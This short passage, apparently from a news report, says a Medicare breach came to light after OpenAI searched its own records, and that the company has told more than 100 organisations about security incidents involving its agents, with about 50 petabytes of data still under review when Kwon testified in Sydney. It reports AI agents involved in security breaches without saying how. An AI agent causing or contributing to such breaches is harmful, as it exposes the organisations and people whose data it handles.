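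The Medicare breach came to light because OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found. The company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. That total covers only what OpenAI has found so far, and the company was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data when Kwon gave evidence in Sydney.
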